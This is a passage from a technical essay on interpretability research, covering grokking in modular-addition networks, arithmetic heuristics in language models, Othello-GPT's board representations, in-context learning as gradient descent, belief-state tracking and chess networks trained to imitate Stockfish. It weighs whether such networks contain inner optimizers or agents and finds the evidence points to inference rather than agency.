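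cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

with a similar formula for the sine. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer c the score

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc.

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles, so the network never has to check whether the sum has passed 113.

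With k = 1 this would work poorly, because an answer off by one would still score 0.998. The network uses five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

Interventions confirmed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. Blocking the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the output layer reads the sum raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

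Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers track how it formed. The network memorized the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the next phase, when the network lost its memorized answers. Gradient descent had been building a general procedure for thousands of steps before test accuracy improved. This was probably possible because even a weak version of the circuit makes the right answer slightly more likely, whereas the partial rules for multiplying 50 signs are no better than chance.

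*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of solution in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that had learned it used all frequencies at once and no simple algorithm was visible. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the earlier analyses had used the wrong mathematical basis. For a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying therefore amounts to adding exponents, and in a basis suited to exponents the network's computation becomes sparse and resembles the addition circuit. A compact procedure can thus look like many unrelated parts when researchers analyze it in the wrong basis.

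### When memorizing costs more than the algorithm

Storing one answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits. A full table of 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the 30 percent used for training would take about 26,000. A network that exploits the fact that a + b equals b + a needs to store only 6,441 answers to cover the full table, or about 44,000 bits.

The algorithm also takes space to store. A computer program for it fits into a few dozen bytes, but a transformer has no built-in cosine, so it has to store ten numbers for each of the 113 inputs and ten for each of the 113 outputs, or 2,260 in all. At eight bits each, which is only a guess at the precision needed, that is about 18,000 bits before counting the middle of the network. The saving over the training table is modest, but it grows with every new example because only the table gets longer.

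The network memorized the training table before it learned the algorithm. It has roughly 227,000 parameters, so storing the table takes only about 0.11 bits per parameter. Something other than a lack of capacity must therefore have favored the algorithm.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it was weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalizes large parameters. The quantity that training minimizes is then

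log loss + (α/2) · (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Log loss alone keeps rewarding confidence even when every answer is right. If the score of the right answer exceeds the 112 others by z, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^−z), which is 0.005 nats at z = 10 and 0.00003 at z = 15. Higher scores generally require larger parameters, so the two terms pull against each other. A circuit (a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores) is *efficient* if it produces high scores from small parameters. When two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can reduce the total by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

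A memorizing circuit has to change with almost every new example, so it needs larger parameters to give the same scores on a larger training set. The general algorithm handles new examples without changing. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient when there are very few examples, and the general algorithm should become more efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues call the size at which this switch happens the critical dataset size. The delay in grokking also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the inefficient one.

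They tested four predictions, one about efficiency itself and three about two previously unreported behaviors. To test the efficiency prediction, they needed networks that only memorized and networks that only used the algorithm. They got the first kind by training on random answers, which leave nothing to generalize, and the second by training on large datasets and confirming that more than 95 percent of the output followed the trigonometric pattern. To produce the same scores, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, but the networks that used the algorithm did not.

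The first new behavior is *ungrokking*. A network that has learned the algorithm should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on small subsets. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, although no example contradicted the algorithm. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay should not affect the subset size at which accuracy falls, since weight decay penalizes both circuits alike. As predicted, the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

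The second is *semi-grokking*, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network uses both. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 networks ended with a clear but partial rise in test accuracy, in one case to 83 percent. Another network's accuracy stayed near 55 percent for ten million passes before it reached 100 percent, perhaps because training had found a more efficient version of the algorithm.

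Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of one critical size is too simple. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples sometimes reached a test accuracy of 70 percent, while networks that already had the algorithm kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The random starting parameters matter too, because they affect which version of the algorithm a network learns.

A larger gap in the theory is that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without some form of regularization, meaning any pressure toward simpler or smaller solutions. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself exerts a similar pressure. The architecture may also contribute. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose structure leaves less freedom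 to memorize and which were expected to skip the long memorization phase.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from the examples in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models learn a general procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, none given extra training on arithmetic. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations and numbers that each fit in a single token.

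The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later layers work out the answer. The researchers then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average value over all arithmetic prompts. They measured performance by the correct answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring answer, scaled so that the full model gets 1 and a model with every part averaged gets 0. The circuit alone got 0.96.

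Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer, were enough to compute the answers. Many responded to patterns a person can recognize. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain interval.

Several such neurons together can identify the answer, though none can alone. For example, if one boosts the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another all numbers ending in 8, and a third all numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 gets a boost from all three.

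To count these rules, Nikankin and colleagues defined types of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, then matched neurons to them automatically. A neuron matched a type if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts the type predicted. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. The 91 percent is a share of neurons, not of the model's correct answers, and the 0.96 describes the whole circuit.

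The causal tests were more informative. When the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. It didn't fall further on the matching problems because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In a second test, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to each problem and switched off neurons from those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

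Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced themselves. The heuristics already accounted for most correct answers at the earliest point where the model did arithmetic well. More of the heuristics found in the final model appeared as training went on, with no cleanup phase like the one in modular addition.

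Whether such machinery reduces loss enough to justify its weights depends partly on how often the text contains arithmetic. Each neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 12,000 weights, so 3,200 neurons have 39 million, or half a percent of the network. By the Chinchilla estimate, they would have to reduce loss by about 3 nats on one token in ten thousand to justify that share. This is plausible for sums, since a uniform guess among a thousand numbers has a loss of 6.9 nats. Neurons in language models also usually serve several unrelated purposes, so arithmetic has to justify only part of that share. Partial rules are easy to fit into neurons that already do something else.

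### A clock inside the heuristics

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add with a version of the circle algorithm.

GPT-J's representation of a number has one part that grows steadily with the number and other parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these parts form a kind of helix, which moves forward as the number grows while also going around. A formula with nine terms describes it, with one term for size and two for each period.

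To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave it one sum and inserted the internal values from a second. Inserting the complete values raised the score of the second sum's answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the values predicted by the helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the representation did about as much harm as removing the entire representation.

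"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that attention heads in GPT-J carry the helices for the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. Near the end of the calculation, the helix for a + b fits the model's internal values well, and inserting it shifts the output toward the right answer. This is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but it doesn't by itself show that the model computed the sum by rotation, since a set of separate rules could produce the same representation.

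The two accounts overlap. A neuron that reads the period-10 part of the helix will respond to results ending in a certain digit. One that reads the period-2 part will separate odd results from even ones, and one that combines size with the long period will respond to results in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues would classify all three as heuristics. They accept that models use periodic features for addition but consider them only part of the mechanism.

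It remains unclear how organized the rules are. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested numbers from 0 to 99 and worked out the mechanism only for addition. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, their formula captured less than a generic summary of the internal values did, so the models may use a different mechanism for those tasks. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the additions right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0. An exact algorithm would get them all right, but a noisy version of one could make as many mistakes as a set of heuristics, so these figures don't show which the models use.

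Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers. They found parallel paths, where one estimates the sum and another computes its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the estimate might be a range from 88 to 97, and the digits 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

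This method is as reliable as the one taught in school if the estimate is close enough. It also needs little storage, since a table for last digits has only 100 entries. Yet neither path is a complete procedure for addition, and the method never carries a digit from one column to the next. Both "heuristics" and "algorithm" describe it fairly well.

The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues study a substitute network whose parts are easier to interpret, then test their conclusions by intervening on the original. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku also received further training after pre-training, so its arithmetic isn't purely a product of log loss. The study also found that Haiku plans rhymes ahead, but adding two numbers this way requires no planning.

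### A board built from local rules

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can change discs in several lines, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has eight layers and 25.3 million parameters and learned from 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. Its training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it predicts legal moves with over 99 percent accuracy.

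The researchers also trained the network without any game that began with a certain opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network still predicted legal moves in those games, so memorized games can't explain its predictions. Probes could also read the state of the board from the network's internal values. A simple linear probe does this almost perfectly if it classifies each square as empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent, rather than as black or white. When researchers changed the internal values so that the probe read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it was using the information.

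A probe shows what a network represents but not how the network computes it. The Othello result therefore left the method of computation open, though for a time it looked like a clear case of a network replacing surface patterns with a compact model of its world. Nikankin and colleagues cite 2024 work that examined the computation and found many heuristics. One applies when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward one of the players. This rule is often right, but it is wrong in some positions, and the network then needs additional layers to reach the correct board.

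The step from the board to legal moves is similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. In three of the middle layers, neurons that each concern a single square detected about 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers reduced the probability of the move by only 1.5 percent on average, as one would expect if many parts contribute to each prediction. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a succinct algorithm running alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Many neurons follow compact rules, but others seem to contribute to more distributed computation.

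Log loss favors adding more such rules. Suppose ten moves are legal and equally likely. If the network doesn't recognize one of them and gives it a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, its average loss in that position rises by 0.37 nats. Putting 1 percent on an illegal move raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats. A new rule that recognizes legal moves the network was missing therefore lowers the loss by itself, even if it sometimes marks an illegal move as legal.

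A person would replay the game, updating the board after each move. That takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board is complete only in the upper layers, and the lower layers at the next move can use only the outputs of lower layers. The network has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves at once, and many rough rules working in parallel suit that constraint.

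One general rule for trapped lines would also save fewer parameters than it seems to. A transformer reuses its weights across the list of moves but not across the squares of the board, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for each of the 64 squares to check them all in one forward pass. The network has 25 million parameters, or about 24,000 for every legal-move pattern, so there is little pressure to use fewer. The 2024 work suggested that a smaller network might have to find a more algorithmic solution.

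One reader of that work doubted that heuristics and algorithms are so sharply distinct. A standard circuit that adds numbers in a few parallel steps consists of simple local operations, none of which looks like an algorithm. The circuit as a whole is algorithmic because a short description generates all of its parts. By this standard, the Othello rules would amount to one algorithm if they were copies of a single rule, shifted around the board. An experimenter could test this by removing from the training games every position with a certain pattern in one corner, while leaving the same pattern everywhere else. A network that had learned the general rule should still recognize the pattern in that corner, while one that had learned a separate rule for each square should miss it.

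### What tips the balance

The modular networks trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, so memorized answers could bring the training loss close to zero. Log loss then gave almost no reason to favor one circuit over another, and the outcome depended on weight decay. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so a memorized answer helps only if the same problem comes up again, while a rule that works on new text lowers the loss immediately. Similarly, when Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, training and test loss fell together, with no long period of memorizing. Abundant data can therefore favor general solutions without much help from regularization.

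But this is pressure against memorizing answers, which heuristics don't do. There are about 500,000 additions with a sum of at most 1,000, and storing them all would take about 5 million bits. A rule that gives the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers has 100 entries and applies to every addition. Such rules generalize well enough to remain useful when data is abundant, and each lowers the loss as soon as the network learns it. A complete algorithm therefore has to outperform the whole collection of rules rather than a table of stored answers.

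Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of grokking depends on there being no circuits between the memorizing and the general ones. In more realistic settings, they expect many families of circuits with different efficiencies and learning speeds. Modular addition is unusual because one identity covers every case. The regularities in ordinary text are mostly partial. In Ruth's dispute with her landlord, for example, knowledge of deposits, evidence and angry tenants each explains some of the text. A single reasoner could replace these partial rules only if it predicted each part of the text about as well as they did.

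Even when training finds a compact algorithm, the result is not an agent. The modular network scores all 113 possible answers in one fixed calculation, without revising any candidate, and outputs the highest-scoring one. Every network that outputs probabilities scores its options, so the scoring doesn't show that the network deliberates among alternatives. Looking ahead wouldn't help Othello-GPT predict moves, because its training games were random and no player in them was trying to win. The trigonometric circuit in the modular network represents two numbers and their sum, so it would answer 37 to 100 + 50 modulo 113 regardless of the consequences.

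## In-context learning: inner optimization without an evident agent

A language model can learn a new rule from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Some small transformers do this by optimization. During the forward pass, they fit a model to the examples they have read and use it to make predictions. They work out a new rule for each text, unlike the circuit for modular addition, which applies the same rule to every input. Researchers can use these transformers to check whether a network that optimizes internally also has an aim.

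### A learning step inside an attention layer

Suppose a network reads two receipts from a fruit stall. One apple cost 2 euros, and an apple and a pear together cost 5. The network must predict the price of two apples and a pear. We can write each purchase as a pair of quantities, so that x₁ = (1, 0) with total y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (1, 1) with total y₂ = 5. The unknown rule is the pair of prices w = (2, 3), so the right answer is 7. Every text comes from a different stall, so stored prices don't help.

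One way to find the prices is to start with both at zero and reduce the squared error on the N receipts by gradient descent:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step with learning rate η changes the prices by

Δw = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

With η = 0.8 and two receipts, the first step gives

Δw = 0.4 × [2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1)] = (2.8, 2.0).

The error L falls from 7.25 to 0.17, and the predicted price of two apples and a pear is 2 × 2.8 + 2.0 = 7.6.

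A network can get the same prediction without ever writing down the prices. For a new purchase x, the step from zero predicts

Δw·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

which here is 0.4 × (2 × 2 + 5 × 3) = 7.6. An attention head computes sums of this form. It derives a key and a value from each earlier token and a query from the current one, multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, and adds up the results. If the keys are the earlier purchases, the values are their totals and the query is the new purchase, the head has carried out a step of gradient descent. Standard attention first turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax operation). Linear attention leaves this out.

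Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and showed that each further layer can take another step. The first layer also subtracts its predictions from the totals on the receipts, which leaves errors of −0.8 and 0.2. The second layer applies the same sum to these errors and adds 0.4 × (−0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) = −0.4, so the prediction falls to 7.2.

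### What trained networks do

The construction shows only that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on random linear rules with ten inputs and ten examples each, never using the same rule twice. A trained network with one linear attention layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient step with the best learning rate. The parameters also matched. After a simple rescaling, the average of the trained and constructed parameters had the same loss as either set alone, which would be surprising if the two networks used different methods.

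Five-layer networks did better than five plain gradient steps. They closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs before each step, so that the error falls more evenly in all directions. The evidence is weaker here because averaging the trained and constructed parameters raised the loss. Networks with softmax attention and the other parts of a standard transformer matched less closely.

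For the smallest case, a single layer of linear attention, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the layer can do no better than one gradient step. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a related result from *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), that the network at its optimum takes one gradient step adjusted by a fixed matrix. So in this setting we know which design gives the lowest loss for the capacity. But a linear attention layer can compute little besides sums like the one in a gradient step, so there were few alternatives.

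These networks minimize squared error rather than log loss, but the difference is small. If a predictor outputs a bell curve of fixed width σ around its guess, its log loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other.

### From examples to next-token prediction

The 2022 networks were trained only on examples followed by a question, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest sequences, each element s is a list of numbers, and the next element is W·s plus noise. Each sequence uses a new matrix W throughout, so a network can't reach the lowest loss by memorizing matrices.

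Nobody gives this network pairs of inputs and answers. It has to notice that each element is the answer to the one before. The first attention layer learned to do this by attending to the current and the previous element and combining them, after which the previous element could be read almost perfectly from the layer's output. Later layers could then fit a matrix Φ to the pairs by reducing

½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φ s(t)‖²,

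summed over the elements read so far.

With a single layer of linear attention, training again produced one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer version, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with an expression containing 16, with almost no loss in performance. The evidence for standard transformers with three and seven attention layers was indirect. As sequences got longer, the networks' errors fell almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm did, although the researchers had tuned that algorithm for low error, not to match the networks. Probes could also read the next element, and an intermediate quantity that the algorithm requires, more accurately from deeper layers. This fits gradual optimization, though probes alone can't confirm it.

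The networks could have learned a simpler rule, which is to find the earlier element most similar to the current one and predict whatever followed it. Attention circuits known as induction heads work roughly this way. On these sequences, the lookup rule got much worse as the lists of numbers got longer, while the error of a least-squares fit hardly changed. The trained networks seem to have learned the least-squares fit instead. Looking up a single best match depends on softmax attention, but when the lists were long enough, the researchers could replace softmax attention with linear attention in any layer after the first with little loss in performance.

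This is the situation in which the 2019 toy model favored inner search, since each sequence needs its own solution and training can't store them all. The sequences also share a form that one short routine can exploit. Gradient descent could easily find that routine, because even one step of it greatly reduces the error.

### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that some transformer can imitate gradient descent on some task. They doubt that we can infer much from this about models trained on ordinary text, which contains few neat lists of examples from a single family of rules.

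Shen and colleagues first argue that the parameters of real models don't match the 2022 construction. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also multiplies by η/N, and they ask how a network would obtain N, the number of examples.

Neither point is decisive. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the individual matrices could look quite different. The 2023 version sums the errors instead of averaging them, so it doesn't need N, but it then has to use one fixed learning rate for both short and long contexts.

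The order of examples is a harder problem for the theory that in-context learning is gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news items in ten different orders, its predictions changed with the order. They conclude that in-context learning in such models is probably not gradient descent, and that the equivalence more generally remains an open hypothesis.

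The result rules out batch gradient descent, but not every method that takes gradient steps. A language model reads from left to right, so it can update the error for each receipt using only that receipt and earlier ones. With this restriction, the two-layer calculation above predicts 8.8 euros if the single apple comes first and 8.16 if it comes second. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that stacking gradient steps under this restriction gives a biased method, and their 2023 theory uses a different algorithm for deep networks.

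Shen and colleagues' other main test compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with training all or part of the model on the same examples. The two changed the model's predictions in different ways, which counts against the claim that in-context learning is hidden fine-tuning of the model itself. The result bears less on von Oswald's hypothesis that the network fits a small temporary model held in its internal values. Von Oswald and colleagues had already expected their 2022 findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

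### Building the solver into the network

If fitting a model to the context is a good use of capacity, networks with a better fitting routine should reach a lower loss on real text. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, tested this by building the routine in. Each of MesaNet's sequence layers turns the text so far into keys k and values v, and finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

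½ Σ ζ ‖v − Φk‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ).

The factor ζ lets the layer gradually give older tokens less weight, and the last term keeps the entries of Φ small. The layer then applies Φ to the current query. Conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, finds the solution in up to 30 steps.

The researchers trained MesaNet, several other recurrent networks and a transformer, each with a billion parameters, on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on government reports, scientific papers and short passages from novels.

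| Network | Novels (Lambada) | Reports (GovReport) | Papers (Qasper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 26.67 | 10.63 | 14.89 |
| Mamba2 | 28.02 | 10.42 | 14.02 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.79 | 9.88 | 13.28 |
| MesaNet | 26.78 | 9.80 | 13.13 |
| Transformer | 27.16 | 9.69 | 12.86 |

On held-out text from the training collection, MesaNet's perplexity was 10.83, against 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.39 for Mamba2. Its lead over Gated DeltaNet is about 0.0055 nats per token. By the Chinchilla estimate, a network of this size would gain as much from 4 or 5 percent more parameters, though that estimate comes from different text and a different tokenizer. Averaged over all six collections, MesaNet matched the transformer.

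MesaNet achieves this lead with equal parameters and data but more computation. Its sequence layers need about 30 times as much arithmetic as Mamba2's in the standard setting, because the multiple roughly equals the number of steps the solver takes. The rest of the network needs the same amount in both models. Stopping each solver once its remaining error is small enough reduces the average to about nine steps, with the same loss.

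The comparison also doesn't test optimization against heuristics. DeltaNet's layers already take one gradient step on the newest token's squared error, and the MesaNet paper shows that Mamba2-style layers can be derived in the same way from a cruder objective. MesaNet replaces a rough inner optimizer with an exact one and performs slightly better.

MesaNet predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 500 tokens of a text, but worse after that. On tests that require finding a fact stated earlier in the text, the transformer scored 52 percent and MesaNet 42. A least-squares layer compresses everything it has read into matrices of fixed size, whereas a transformer can still access the exact words. In a long exchange between Ruth and her landlord, copying the sum he named three emails ago may help prediction more than any fitted model of his emails.

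MesaNet also can't show whether gradient descent would build an exact solver by itself, because the researchers wrote the solver. Training determined only which keys and values the solver fits.

### Tracking a hidden state

A predictor may encode the rule behind a sequence and still have to infer its position in the process. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A predictor that has inferred its position in the cycle has a loss of zero on the first two tokens and 0.69 nats on the random bit, an average of 0.23 nats per token, compared with 0.69 nats on every token for a predictor that ignores the context.

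This source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states an observer can't see and emits a token with each move. The best predictor keeps a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state after the tokens so far. When a new token arrives, the update is

new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × (probability that i emits this token and moves to j),

summed over the states i and scaled so that the beliefs add up to one.

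Before reading anything, the predictor gives each place in the cycle a probability of one third. If it then reads a 1, that token is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

Log loss scores only next-token predictions, but a predictor can lower its total loss by tracking more than the next token's probabilities. At the start, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are equally likely again after the tokens 1, 0, but beliefs about later tokens should differ. If a 0 comes next, a predictor that has read 1, 0, 0 can be certain that a 1 follows, while one that has read only 0 can give that 1 a probability of at most 2/3. A predictor that treated the two situations as the same would incur no extra loss on the 0, but an extra 0.41 nats on the 1 after it.

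Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers. They trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about Mess3 gives each hidden state a probability, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible beliefs form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 internal values in the network's last layer to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the map sent every point to the center of the triangle.

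In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal could reflect either. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so the two explanations can be tested separately. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not those between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when all layers were combined. The last layer can drop distinctions that no longer affect the next token.

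*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks show the same geometry, so the result doesn't depend on attention. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when several hidden processes run at once, the network can keep a separate belief for each, which takes less capacity than a joint belief over all combinations. For five independent processes with three states each, separate beliefs take 10 numbers, while a joint belief would take 242.

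### Belief states in language models

Two studies from 2026 used settings closer to ordinary language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he pushed its internal values in one of eight directions. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbor on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear map from the transformer's internal values recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. But a network trained on text where the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test, so most of the score came from recognizing the current direction rather than from learning which directions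 follow which.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing language models without further training. The models read 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs from the models' internal values with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in those values with a different one, the models' predictions moved toward those that the new belief implied. Random replacements didn't have this effect. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs to make predictions, as well as representing them.

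However, direct rules explain much of the behavior. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses the correct probabilities given roughly the last four letters. For a two-letter process, such a rule is a table with 16 entries. Some middle layers contained better information than the model used in its output. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, and they leave open whether the extra information in a belief affects predictions beyond the next token.

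Updating a belief is a fixed calculation that weighs hypotheses by the evidence. It need not search for anything or improve a candidate solution, so these findings are stronger evidence for inference inside language models than for inner optimization.

### Induction or agency

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks "mesa-optimizers" and present them as a concrete toy model of what the 2019 paper described. The internal search is over possible matrices Φ, its objective is squared error on the context, and each layer reduces the errors left by the previous one.

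This reading is reasonable for the deeper networks but strained for a single layer, which computes one weighted sum and never compares two candidates. One could equally say that the layer predicts the new price from the old receipts, giving more weight to similar purchases, which sounds like a heuristic.

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant preferred to call this kind of learned inference "mesa-induction" and reserve "mesa-optimizer" for agents. Another accepted the new term. He regards induction as a restricted type of optimization and had never meant to imply agency. Their disagreement was about terminology, and both left open whether any network also has aims.

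The networks' mistakes give some evidence about whether they aim at accuracy. Tripling every quantity and total in the fruit example raises the right answer from 7 to 21, but the single gradient step predicts 205 because its learning rate is too large for the new data. The trained layers in the 2022 experiments failed on larger inputs in the same way. A predictor that aimed at accuracy and could act on that aim would take smaller steps.

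The 2023 networks made a similar mistake when the researchers gave them examples followed by a question. They had learned that each element is the answer to the one before, so they also treated each new input as the answer to the previous example's label. In the fruit example, this would mean predicting the next customer's basket from the previous customer's bill. This made their predictions worse until the researchers trained a separator token to put between the examples.

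MesaNet's stopping rule compares a numerical error with a threshold, so the network spends more steps on some tokens than on others. The calculation includes no estimate of what the extra steps will achieve later. This is relevant to the argument that a good predictor must decide what to think about, and therefore has to plan.

These systems also don't choose outputs for their effects. Suppose the text mentions that the stall owner will halve his prices if the network predicts a low total. The least-squares fit has no term for this, and a belief tracker would treat it only as evidence about what text comes next. None of these experiments tested whether a large language model reasons about the effects of its own predictions. An agent would need beliefs and fitted models too, so we can't tell from finding them in a network whether an agent is using them.

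## Chess networks: stored judgment, search and look-ahead

Looking ahead helps a lot in chess, unlike in Othello-GPT's random games, and the leading programs search possible continuations before they move. Developers also train chess networks by cross-entropy to predict the results of such searches. A network that does this well in one forward pass must have stored a lot of judgment in its parameters, learned to look ahead in its layers, or both.

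In the three-move example, a good predictor had to allow for blunders. Here, a strong search supplies the target, so a network that predicts it well also plays well.

### Imitating an engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal ranges and trained transformers to predict which range each move's estimate fell into, using cross-entropy loss with the target spread slightly over neighboring ranges.

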